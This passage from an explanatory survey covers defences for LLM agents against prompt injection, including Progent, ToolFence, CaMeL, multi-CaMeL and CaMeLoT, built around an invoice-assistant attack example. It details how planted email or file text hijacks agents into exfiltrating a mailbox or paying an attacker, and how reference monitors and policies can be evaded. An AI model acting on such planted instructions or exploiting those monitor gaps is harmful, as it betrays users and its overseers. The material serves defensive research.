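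A contract can make the opinion binding. A business that buys the invoice assistant could require conformity with EN 304 223, and each "shall" in the standard would then be an obligation on the seller. The buyer would still need to write its own clause on account numbers, because an assistant could meet the standard and still pay any account given in an email.

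## Restricting an agent's tools and access

An assistant with no tool for sending email cannot forward a mailbox, whatever instructions are injected into its input. Withholding tools is the simplest architectural defence, but deciding which ones to withhold is often hard because somebody needs most of them, and many become dangerous only in combination.

### Rules about combinations

In June 2025 Willison called one such combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has all three, and removing any one prevents the theft. Copilot had all three in the EchoLeak attack.

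The invoice assistant has them too, since the user's mailbox is both private data and a source of untrusted content, and the assistant can send email. Removing the email tool would stop variant A, the forwarded mailbox, if the assistant had no other way to send data out. A bank payment, for example, often has a reference field with room for a password. Removing the tool would not stop variant B, the payment to the attacker's account, which involves no data theft and doesn't need email.

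Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, from October 2025, covers more than data theft. It concerns three properties of an agent:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change things or communicate externally.

Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of these in a session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. The invoice assistant needs all three, so it needs supervision. The rule handles variant B better than the trifecta does, but it doesn't specify what the supervisor should check. A user could follow the rule and still pay the attacker by approving a payment because the supplier's name and the amount look right.

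Agents with only two of the properties can still do harm. Cline's triage agent read strangers' issues and could run commands. Its developers could have overlooked the shared cache and concluded that the agent had no sensitive access and needed no supervision. Counting the properties separately for each session has a similar weakness, because an agent's stored memory can carry planted text from a session with one pair of properties into a session with another.

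Both rules are useful before a developer adds a tool, because they take a minute to apply and often reveal a problem. But a developer can't use them to tell a payment to the supplier from a payment to a thief. That requires a check on the payment itself.

### Least privilege and the reference monitor

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which is that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. A developer can apply part of this principle to the invoice assistant in advance, for example by giving it no access to personnel files, but the rest depends on the request. The assistant needs the payment tool once to pay an invoice and not at all to summarise the inbox. Permissions that never change have to cover every request a user might make, so they are too broad for almost any single request.

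James Anderson's 1972 report for the US Air Force described the reference monitor, the component that enforces access limits. It must check every action, be tamperproof, and be small enough for people to verify.

An agent's designer can easily violate the first two conditions. Checking only tool calls breaks the first, as EchoLeak's image request shows. The second fails if the monitor's rules are in a file on the agent's machine and the agent can run commands there, because it may be able to change them. The third condition is the reason to keep the language model out of the decision. Nobody can inspect a model's billions of weights and establish what it will do with an email, but a programmer can verify a few lines of code that compare an account number with a list.

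### Three patterns that need only one model

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can reliably meet this standard, so they describe six designs that each give up some generality. Three use a single model, and the other three use additional model calls to handle untrusted text separately.

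In the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results, so text planted in them cannot mislead it. A customer service agent might choose between fetching a link to the last order and opening the page for changing a password. An invoice assistant built this way could start a payment for an invoice already in the company's accounting system, but it could not find an invoice in an email.

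This pattern shifts most of the work to the developer, who has to write the actions in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that organises a user's files and find that, with fixed commands, it mostly can't find files from a loose description, which was the main reason to use a language model. In a furniture shop's chatbot, the pattern would block legitimate requests that the developers hadn't thought of.

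In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model writes a list of tool calls before the agent reads anything untrusted, and the runtime permits only those calls. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. The plan is to read the calendar and then send one email to the boss's address, with a body that the model fills in after reading the calendar. A planted calendar entry can change what the email contains, but it cannot add a second email or change the recipient.

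For the invoice assistant, the plan would be one inbox search and one payment. This stops variant A, because no step sends email, but it doesn't stop variant B, because the model fills in the account number after reading the supplier's email.

Even a short plan can be dangerous if its tools are general. The file assistant's plan might use only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that planted text could still lead the agent to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. So the developer needs to fix the order of the tools and as many of their arguments as possible.

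How much a fixed plan limits an agent depends on the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect it to limit an email and calendar assistant only slightly, since outside text should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes. Even so, if the user asks the assistant to notify their regular collaborators, the plan must handle an unknown number of recipients. A fixed plan is more limiting for an agent that answers questions from a database, because the agent can no longer look at the results, decide they are inadequate and try another query.

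Context minimisation defends against prompt injection in the user's own message. In one example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and includes text meant to obtain a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the runtime deletes the customer's message before the model writes the reply. The customer's text can influence the query but not how the model presents the price. Deleting the message would also help a user who had innocently pasted text from a hostile website.

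Removing the user's prompt after it has been turned into a query does not protect against instructions in the material that the query returns, such as a supplier's email. The model also writes its answer without the user's original wording, so it loses any detail missing from the query.

### Progent: a policy for each request

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is a reference monitor that applies least privilege separately to each request. It sits between an agent and its tools and compares each tool call with a policy. A language model normally writes the policy, but the comparison is done without one.

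A policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the call's arguments meet certain conditions. The conditions can compare numbers, require an exact value, check whether a value is in a list, or match a text pattern. A rule can also specify whether the runtime responds to a blocked call by ending the session, asking the user, or returning a message to the agent so that it can continue with the rest of the task.

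Here are two rules for the invoice assistant, written for illustration in a simplified form of Progent's notation:

```
allow  send_money when { recipient in ["SUPPLIER-ACCOUNT"] }
forbid send_money when { not (amount ≤ 5000) },
       fallback request user inspection
```

Progent checks the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. It allows a payment of 1,200 to the supplier's account, but asks the user to decide on a payment of 9,000 to the same account. It blocks a payment of 1,200 to the attacker's account because no rule matches it. It also blocks forwarding the mailbox, since no rule mentions email.

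The order of the rules matters because a payment of 9,000 to the attacker's account would match the "forbid" rule and go to the user, who might approve it, while a smaller payment to that account would fail outright. A careful author would add a rule that blocks payments to unknown accounts, whatever the amount.

#### Who writes the policy

Progent uses a language model to write a separate policy for each user request, since nobody can write them all by hand. The model receives only the request and the descriptions of the tools, which Shi and colleagues assume are trustworthy, so a planted email cannot influence the first policy. Companies can also write permanent rules by hand and give them priority over anything the model writes.

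That policy may be too narrow once the agent starts work. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to do whatever a to-do email from Alice says. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email contains a request to summarise recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs more tools.

After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy might need to change, without seeing the call's result. If it decides yes, it reads the result and proposes a new policy. An attacker may be able to influence the model at this stage, so ordinary software takes over the decision.

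Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows, and P′ the proposed replacement. Progent applies P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one did not. Progent tests this condition with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values could satisfy a set of logical conditions. Here it looks for a tool call that P′ allows and P forbids. If such a call exists, the change is an expansion, and Progent requires approval. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement: between approvals, the set of permitted calls can shrink but never grow.

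In the to-do example, adding the Slack tools expands the agent's access. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, limiting messages to that name narrows its access, and this change takes effect immediately. If an injected instruction then causes the model to propose adding the email tool, the solver identifies this as another expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

#### What can still go wrong

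The guarantee depends on a sound initial policy and on someone refusing bad expansions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that writing policies by hand is error-prone, and that hostile tool results may cause a policy update to relax the rules. Xiang and colleagues object that Progent gives unrestricted outside text to the model that revises the policy. The solver addresses this problem only if the approver exercises judgement. If the owner has set Progent to approve every expansion, a deceived model can add whatever permissions the attacker wants.

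Narrowing a policy can also help an attacker. Suppose the first policy allows one payment to any account, because the user did not give the supplier's account number. The model then reads the planted email and proposes to restrict payments to the account listed there. The new policy allows fewer calls, so Progent applies it automatically, and the assistant can now pay only the attacker's account. A permanent rule that limits payments to verified supplier accounts would prevent this.

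Progent also does not address harm done through an agent's text alone. Its coverage of tools depends on how the owner installs it. When installed as a proxy between the agent and external tool servers, it requires no changes to the agent but does not cover tools built into the agent. Developers can cover those too by adding a few lines to the agent's code.

#### The designers' results

Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly with GPT-4o, which both ran the agent and wrote its policies. They set Progent to approve every policy expansion automatically, to represent a careless user.

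| Benchmark | Attack success without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Agent Security Bench | 70.3% | 3.9% |

Agent Security Bench is a test with ten agent scenarios. On both benchmarks, the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before.

Most of the improvement on AgentDojo came from the first policy, which the model wrote before reading any untrusted text. With updates switched off, attack success was 2.5%. Automatic updates lowered it further, presumably because narrowing the policy prevented more attacks than the approved expansions allowed. Refusing every expansion was the most secure automatic setting. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a person would have had few to review.

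When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. However, this result shows what Progent can do with an ideal reviewer, because Shi and colleagues assumed that the person would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients and would recognise a malicious address.

The AgentDojo figure also leaves out two attacks from the travel environment, in which planted text leads the agent to choose a different hotel. Shi and colleagues consider such attacks out of scope because an attacker who controls the hotel information could falsify it instead. That is a fair reason, but the figure then excludes cases that a policy over tool calls is poorly suited to stop, because the agent uses the right tool for the wrong beneficiary, as in variant B.

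On Agent Security Bench, most of the remaining attacks used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues reduced the success rate to zero with handwritten rules that included which tools to trust. They also tried three adaptive attacks, including text aimed at the model that updates the policy, and these raised attack success only marginally. All these figures come from Progent's designers, so independent tests deserve more weight.

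### Why a list of permitted tools is not enough

A simpler monitor could check only each tool's name against a list, but the full results from Aljumaily and colleagues show that this achieves little. The counts of attack variants come from running each monitor's code without a live model, and the success rates from tests with the two small Qwen2.5 models.

| What the monitor checks | Variants admitted, of 33 | Attacks that succeeded, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Attacks that succeeded, 7-billion-parameter model |
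|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33 | 66% | 86% |
| Tool names | 27 | 42% | 67% |
| Tool names and simple rules on arguments | 18 | 10% | 21% |
| The same, with rules hardened against tricks | 6 | 9% | 22% |
| Tools and arguments tied to the current task, and where confidential data goes | 1 | 1.3% | 7.7% |

The hardened rules catch tricks such as an extra recipient in a list or a web address that resembles an approved one. They made no clear difference in the tests with live models because the attacks there did not vary the form of the arguments. In a simulation where the attacker varied the form over up to 25 attempts, attacks succeeded 84.6% of the time against the simple rules and 30.8% against the hardened rules.

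The study's other results for persistent attackers, fully compromised models, human reviewers and incomplete policies also come from simulation. Aljumaily and colleagues had to assume how often a model would obey planted text, and when they measured this on a real model, the assumed pattern was wrong. Using the measurements instead barely changed the results for the monitors, because the monitors don't rely on the model to resist planted text.

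The strictest monitor had an advantage in both the simulated and the live tests because it enforced the same definition of an authorised action that the researchers used for scoring. A real developer will forget some rules. In the simulation, when each rule had a one-in-five chance of being missing, average harm from a fully compromised model rose from 0.69 to 1.62 on a ten-point scale.

A strict monitor can also protect users from a model's own mistakes. With no monitor and no attack, the smaller model took unauthorised actions in 40% of runs and completed half of its tasks. With the strictest monitor, it took none and completed 71%. The larger model made no such mistakes and completed 99% of its tasks with or without the monitor.

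### When the attacker chooses the arguments

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) uses the term "within-tool hijacking" for attacks that keep the intended tool but change a sensitive argument, as in variant B. Common tests can understate this problem. Only 85 of the 609 AgentDojo attack pairs used in the paper are of this type, so a monitor that checks only tool names can still score well overall.

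Checking names can also be too strict. With Alibaba's Qwen3-max model, a filter that removed tools the task did not seem to need cut attack success from 21.2% to 1.5%, but also cut completion of ordinary tasks from 66.3% to 48.3%. Li and colleagues report that their own system, ToolFence, cut attack success to zero and lowered task completion only to 64.3%.

ToolFence grants an agent permission for a particular action rather than for a tool in general. A model that sees only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools writes these permissions. For each argument, it chooses one of three conditions:

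- the value must match the user's request or a trusted record;
- the value must come from a particular source, such as a file the user has named;
- the agent may choose the value, because it has no security significance.

ToolFence also limits how many times an agent can use each permission to take an action with outside effects. For a request to pay $100 to a named recipient, it would permit one payment of exactly that amount to that recipient. Ordinary code checks each call, so the agent can't pay somebody else or pay the same person twice.

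Argument checks provide much of the protection. In a test on Agent Security Bench with the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B, attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time against the full system and 24.0% of the time without these checks. The checks barely affected the agent's usefulness, as it completed 44.3% of tasks under attack with them and 45.0% without them.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) explains why the simplest rule, rejecting every sensitive value that came from untrusted content, would break legitimate work. If a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, the agent learns the file's identifier only from the search results. The paper distinguishes between outside text that supplies a detail of an authorised action and outside text that adds a new action, such as sending a copy to a stranger. This distinction works well for variant A but helps less with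 variant B, where the supplier's real account number and the attacker's both supply the same missing detail.

ToolFence can tell a genuine account number from a false one if they come from different places. When the user has named a particular invoice, an account number from another message fails the check. But if the attacker has taken over the supplier's email account and altered the invoice, the false number comes from the approved source and passes. Labels that record a value's origin have the same limit, because a false value can come from the correct source.

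Li and colleagues encountered a related failure in AgentDojo's banking environment. All five unauthorised calls that got past the full set of checks came from one task. In that task, the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's, so the number came from the most trusted source.

ToolFence's first set of permissions can omit legitimate steps, so it sends omitted steps to a separate model for review. Without these reviews, the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, which was lower than with no defence. However, the reviews also give an attacker a way to obtain new permissions.

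On AgentLAB, a benchmark in which attackers spread their instructions across several records, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate with Qwen3-max from 76.3% without a defence to 29.4%. Li and colleagues attribute some of the remaining successful attacks to permissions that were too broad. The scattered instructions made a harmful action look necessary for the user's task, so the reviewing model could approve it.

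## Separating the plan from untrusted content

Progent and ToolFence check an agent's actions after its model has read the attacker's text. Other defences keep that text away from the model that chooses the actions. In the invoice example, that model would plan an inbox search and one payment without reading the supplier's email.

### One model plans and another reads

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes a hypothetical assistant called Marvin. Its user asks it to update a to-do list with the action items from Julia's latest email. Marvin has to read email to do this, and any email might contain an instruction to delete all the others.

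Willison's design divides the work between two models. The privileged model reads the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted content. The quarantined model reads the untrusted content but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer under a name, such as ACCOUNT, and gives the privileged model only the name. The privileged model can then generate a call that pays the account stored in ACCOUNT without reading the account number or any other part of the email.

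This design stops variant A of the invoice attack, the forwarded mailbox, because the quarantined model can only return a value, even if the text completely deceives it. Variant B still works because that value may be the attacker's account number. In April 2025, Willison welcomed a new Google DeepMind system that addressed this flaw in his own pattern.

### How CaMeL runs a request

That system is CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It handles a request in five steps:

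1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python. The restrictions rule out features that would make the program hard to analyse, such as open-ended loops.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model as a function and specifies the form of the answer, such as an email address.
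4. The interpreter attaches tags to every value, recording which sources it came from and who may read it. A value calculated from others inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. According to TechSpot, the interpreter can also ask the user to confirm a sensitive action.

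CaMeL's designers call the tags capabilities. Each one is a record attached to a piece of data, and the policies determine what it permits, whereas a capability in Hardy's sense grants access to a file.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the tags with a calendar event. The user and the people invited may read the event, so a policy could stop the agent from emailing its details to anyone else. The event's description counts as trusted only if the user wrote it. The interpreter often gets this information only when it fetches the event.

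### The invoice attack under CaMeL

For the request to pay a supplier's December invoice, the privileged model might write this program, shown here in simplified notation:

```
emails  = search_inbox(supplier="SUPPLIER", month="December")
invoice = ask_quarantined("Find the amount and account number.",
                          emails, returns=Invoice)
send_money(recipient=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
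```

"Invoice" is a form with two fields, one for an amount and one for an account number. The tags would look roughly like this:

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's name and the month | The user | Anyone |
| The emails | The inbox, and so whoever wrote them | The user and the other people on each email |
| The amount and account number | The same emails, through the quarantined model | The same people |

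In variant A, the supplier's email contains an instruction to forward the mailbox. The quarantined model reads it on the second line and may try to comply, but it can only fill in the form. The interpreter runs only the program, which has no line that sends email. At worst, the form contains nonsense and the payment fails. The defence works without any component recognising the email as malicious.

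In variant B, the quarantined model enters the attacker's account number in the form. The program runs exactly as it would for a genuine invoice, so the outcome depends on the policy for "send_money". With no policy, the interpreter pays the attacker. A policy that accepts account numbers only from the user would block the payment, but it would also block payment of every genuine invoice that arrives by email.

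A better policy would accept account numbers from the company's own supplier list:

```
def check_send_money(recipient, amount):
    if sources(recipient) ⊆ {user, supplier_list} and amount ≤ 5000:
        return Allowed
    return Denied
```

The privileged model would also have to change the program to take only the amount from the email and look up the account number in the supplier list, so that the attacker's number has no effect.

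AgentDojo's banking tests contain both kinds of attack. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) sorts the tests' 144 pairs of user task and attack. In 97 pairs, the attacker needs an action that a program for the user's task would never contain, as in variant A. In the other 47, the program might already contain every action the attacker needs, as in variant B. Separation alone should therefore stop about two-thirds of the attacks.

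### What CaMeL guarantees

The main guarantee is control-flow integrity. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define this to mean that an agent's actions stay within a plan determined only by the user's instruction and other trusted information. In symbols:

plan = P(request, tool descriptions)

actions = run(plan, untrusted data)

The privileged model, P, writes the program, and the interpreter, "run", executes it. Only the interpreter receives untrusted data. That data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs and what values the tools receive, but it cannot add a line to the program.

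The second guarantee is that the interpreter enforces a set of policies S on every tool call. Peters-Gill and colleagues call a system with both guarantees "CaMeL-secure" under S. If S is empty, only control-flow integrity remains, and variant B succeeds.

Both guarantees depend on assumptions that can fail in practice.

The privileged model writes the program, so its input must be trustworthy. Hostile text that the user pastes into the request, or a poisoned tool description, would reach this model.

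The program also must not let untrusted text determine which tools it calls. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on a task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The privileged model wrote a loop that called the matching tool for each instruction in the file. The program therefore contained every possible action, and the attacker only had to choose one. The attack succeeded in two runs.

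The policies work only if the tags are accurate. Garby and colleagues found that when a program inserted an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, the interpreter treated the result as trusted. They also found ways for secrets to leak, including through branches the program does not take. CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is sound, and its designers called formalising it a "crucial direction" for further work. In a single agent, these errors weaken the policies but do not let an attacker add lines to the program.

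Finally, someone has to write good policies. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) note that this takes expertise, that there is no method for deriving them automatically, and that users differ in what they are willing to share.

### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL's designers reportedly found that it solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many input tokens. These figures changed between versions of the paper, so they are best treated as approximate.

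Policies can greatly reduce the number of tasks CaMeL completes. Garby and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each, with no attack under way. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of the 48 runs without policies and 18 with them. With MiMo-v2.5, the number fell from 34 to 18 when policies were added. Sixteen tasks are too few for precise estimates, but the drop was large for both models.

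Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on all 97 of AgentDojo's user tasks with policies on, using the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. It completed 49. At least 17 of the others ended because a policy blocked the program, and 22 failed because the program did not do what the user wanted. A real user could approve some of the blocked actions, which would let more tasks succeed but require more of the user's attention.

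CaMeL's privileged model has to write code for tool output it will never see. An ordinary agent can work out a tool's output format by looking at the output, but with CaMeL, developers have to describe each tool's format in full. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider this a modest job that a developer needs to do only once.

Better documentation doesn't help with action-open requests, such as "Do whatever Alice's email says." The privileged model cannot write the right program without reading the email, and reading it would break the separation. Foerster and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limit of the two-model design.

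### Agents that operate a screen

An agent that operates a computer through its screen seems badly suited to this approach. A policy can refer to a tool such as "send_money" because its meaning is clear, but a click at certain coordinates might log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen then. Such agents also normally take a screenshot after each action and use it to choose the next one, so their planning model constantly reads untrusted content.

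Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to this setting by having the privileged model plan for everything it expects might appear. The model writes a program full of branches before the agent takes its first screenshot. Each part of the program follows the same routine:

1. Observe: the program asks a quarantined vision model to describe the screen.
2. Verify: the program asks a quarantined model whether that description matches an expected condition, such as the presence of a cookie banner. The interpreter uses the answer to select a branch.
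3. Act: the program asks for the coordinates of a particular button and clicks there. If the screen does not change, it can try a different description of the button.

The method is called NOVA, for "navigating via observation, verification, and action". Most web tasks involve the same obstacles, so the privileged model's standing instructions include advice on cookie banners, missing buttons and searching within a site. The model can then focus on what is specific to the user's request.

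The resulting programs are much longer than those for AgentDojo:

| Average per program | AgentDojo | Computer use without NOVA | Computer use with NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

On any given attempt, about half of a NOVA program is fallbacks that do not run. These fallbacks greatly improve performance. On 60 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark that uses real desktop applications, the system solved 11 within three attempts without NOVA and 35 with it.

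The researchers report that their system keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld. This figure is based on the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved in one attempt without the defence. The protected system solved 62 of these when it had five attempts at each and one success was enough. With a single attempt, it solved 31, or 28%. The higher figure applies in practice only if somebody can tell which attempt worked and the failed attempts did no damage.

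The claim that the design improved UI-TARS, a small open-weight model, by 19% needs a similar qualification. The unprotected model scored 24.4% on the full set of 369 tasks and the protected version scored 29.0%, but the protected version had three attempts at each task. With one attempt, it would have scored about 22%, slightly below the unprotected model. The 24.4% and 29.0% scores both include 30 tasks that the benchmark counts as solved by default.

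The privileged model's quality mattered more than the vision model's. On the same 60 tasks, three very different vision models solved between 65% and 68% within five attempts. Better planning models may therefore narrow the gap without changing the security design.

Foerster and colleagues also tried NOVA with Fides, another two-model system, which calls its planning model again at each step but hides the values that tools return. The Fides version solved about as many tasks as the CaMeL version, but used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL. To make it work, they had to let the planning model see some yes-or-no answers about the screen. Repeated questions could gradually reveal what was on the screen, so they limited the number of steps.

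Their system guarantees only control-flow integrity. It has no data policies because a click has no fixed meaning on which to base a rule. An attacker can therefore still mislead the vision model, for instance by disguising an advertisement as a cookie banner, and steer the agent along a branch the program already contains.

### Several agents

Businesses increasingly divide work among several agents, with a coordinator that calls the others as tools. For example, one agent might read invoices and another might make payments. Running CaMeL inside each agent does not protect the whole system, as Peters-Gill and colleagues showed with three agents using GPT-5.2.

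The user asked the coordinator to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack. The coordinator called a database agent, which returned the records along with an instruction the researchers had planted there. The coordinator's quarantined model summarised the records. Up to this point, CaMeL had worked as intended, and the attack had not changed either agent's program.

The coordinator's program then inserted the summary into a written request to a third agent, which handled notifications. That agent treated the request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added a line to its program that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. The researchers call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

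They also proved that the problem is general. Their result covers systems arranged as a tree, in which each agent except the coordinator has one parent that calls it. It assumes that some user request will lead an agent to use one tool's result in its next call to a tool or another agent. Suppose agent X has a tool that returns untrusted data. There are two cases:

- If X has an agent below it, some request leads X to put the untrusted data into an instruction for that agent.
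- If X has only a parent, some request leads X to return the data to the parent, which puts it into a second instruction to X.

Either way, untrusted data reaches a privileged model and can change its plan. Any such system with more than one agent and at least one untrusted tool therefore lacks control-flow integrity, even if each agent has it individually. The proof shows only that at least one request exposes the system.

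The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, replaces the single written request between agents with a message and a set of named values. The receiving agent's privileged model reads the message but cannot see the values, which its program can fetch while running. The coordinator would send the message "Send the provided content to the recipient" and put Julie's name and the summary in the named values. The interpreter blocks any call whose message depends on a tool's output, and it keeps each value's tags when the value moves between agents.

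Every privileged model then works only from trusted text. In principle, replacing each call to an agent with that agent's own program would produce one large plan that depends only on the user's request. The guarantee covers only systems arranged as a tree. It also relies more heavily on the interpreter than the single-agent version does, because a wrongly tagged untrusted value could get into a message. Peters-Gill and colleagues built on CaMeL's interpreter and acknowledge that theirs shares some of its tracking errors.

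The protocol was tested by dividing AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents and running 949 attack cases on each of five models. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
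| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

Running CaMeL in each agent achieved nearly all of the reduction, and every attack that still succeeded was a case of boundary laundering. The 0.2% probably understates the danger, since the attacks came from a general benchmark and an attacker who knew about the boundary could target it. None of these tests used data policies, so the zeros in the last column do not mean that multi-CaMeL would stop variant B.

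On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark for agents that manage industrial equipment, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL lowered it by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by another 0.85.

Some failures happened because the coordinator could not react to what it received. If an agent could not find data for the requested dates, it sometimes returned data for nearby dates instead. The coordinator's program, which its model had written in advance, used this data as though it were correct.

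### Checking a program before it runs

CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, so an agent may work on a task for a long time before a policy stops its last step. A check on one call also cannot enforce a rule about the whole task, such as closing every support ticket the agent opens. CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues built on top of CaMeL, checks the whole program before the interpreter runs any of it.

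CaMeLoT converts the program into a finite-state machine, a map of every point the program can reach and every step between those points. It marks which tool the program calls at each point and which arguments come from untrusted sources. A program called a model checker then searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. The rules are in temporal logic, which can describe the order of events. Two rules for the invoice assistant might be:

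AG(send_money ⇒ recipient_trusted)

A[¬send_money U approval_given]

"AG" means "at every point on every path", so under the first rule every payment must go to an account number from a trusted source. "U" means "until", so under the second rule the assistant cannot make a payment until somebody has approved it.

CaMeLoT checks the invoice program before the assistant opens any email. The map has five points: the start, the inbox search, the extraction, the payment and the end. CaMeLoT marks the account number as untrusted because it comes from the quarantined model. The model checker finds that the payment breaks the first rule and returns the path that leads to it. CaMeLoT turns this path into an explanation for the privileged model, which can rewrite the program to use the supplier list before it runs.

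If the check succeeds, every path on the map obeys the rules. But the map leaves out the conditions on branches and loops, so it includes paths that could never occur, and CaMeLoT may reject a safe program because of one of them. The map also contains no actual values, so it can show that an account number will come from the supplier list but not that the number is correct. CaMeL still has to check facts known only at run time, such as who can read a shared file.

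CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for tools that change something. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran both systems on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and set aside the 22 that failed under both. The systems agreed on 59 of the remaining 75 tasks, completing 42 and blocking 17. These runs contained no attacks, so they show how closely the two sets of rules match but not how well CaMeLoT resists prompt injection.

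Another test used an agent that investigates security alerts. The researchers wrote seven unsafe programs, including one that disconnected a computer without approval and one that left an incident ticket open. CaMeLoT rejected all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. The researchers expected this result because they had chosen rules that CaMeL cannot easily express. The test shows what CaMeLoT can express but is not a fair comparison of overall security.

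CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request, so that planted text cannot quietly stop the agent from doing its job. A model identifies the actions the user wants, using a fixed list of rule types, and ordinary code turns its choices into temporal logic. On AgentDojo, the model identified exactly the right state-changing actions for 85 of the 97 tasks.

Checking the program does not fix errors in the interpreter that runs it. Garby and colleagues addressed such errors by designing a programming language for agents, LLMbda, and using the proof assistant Lean to verify how it tracks untrusted and secret data. The proof applies to every program in the language, including programs a model writes during a task. It covers only the core language, so an agent's designer still has to tag the data from each tool correctly.

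The Randori agent also lets the planning model accept a particular untrusted value, such as the amount in a bill the user wants to pay. The model decides this before any outside text can influence it, and the exception is visible in the program. On the AgentDojo banking tasks, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on.

Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The planning model had made an exception in advance to accept whatever the file contained. Disabling such exceptions stopped the attack, but it also caused legitimate requests to pay a bill from a file to fail.

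## Tracking where data came from

CaMeL's interpreter tags every value with its sources and checks the tags before each tool call. This is a form of information-flow control, a technique about fifty years old. The technique also works in an ordinary agent loop, where the model chooses each step after seeing the last result rather than following a program written in advance. A developer can label the data in the loop and use the labels to determine what the agent may still do.

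### Labels and how they combine

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces the approach to Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Denning labeled data and ordered the labels by how restrictive they are. Information may move only to places with a label at least as restrictive as its own, so a secret can't end up in a public file. This protects confidentiality by controlling who may read the data.

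In 1977, Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation published similar rules for integrity, meaning how far a system may rely on the data. Under Biba's strict rule, a program may not read anything less trustworthy than itself. A milder rule, the "low-water mark", lets the program read anything but lowers its integrity level to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied these ideas to agents at Microsoft. In the simplest version, data is either trusted or untrusted. A value derived from two others receives their "join", written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both:

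label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

A confidentiality label can be a list of permitted readers. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

The labels matter when the agent tries to act. For a consequential action, such as a payment, the strict policy is:

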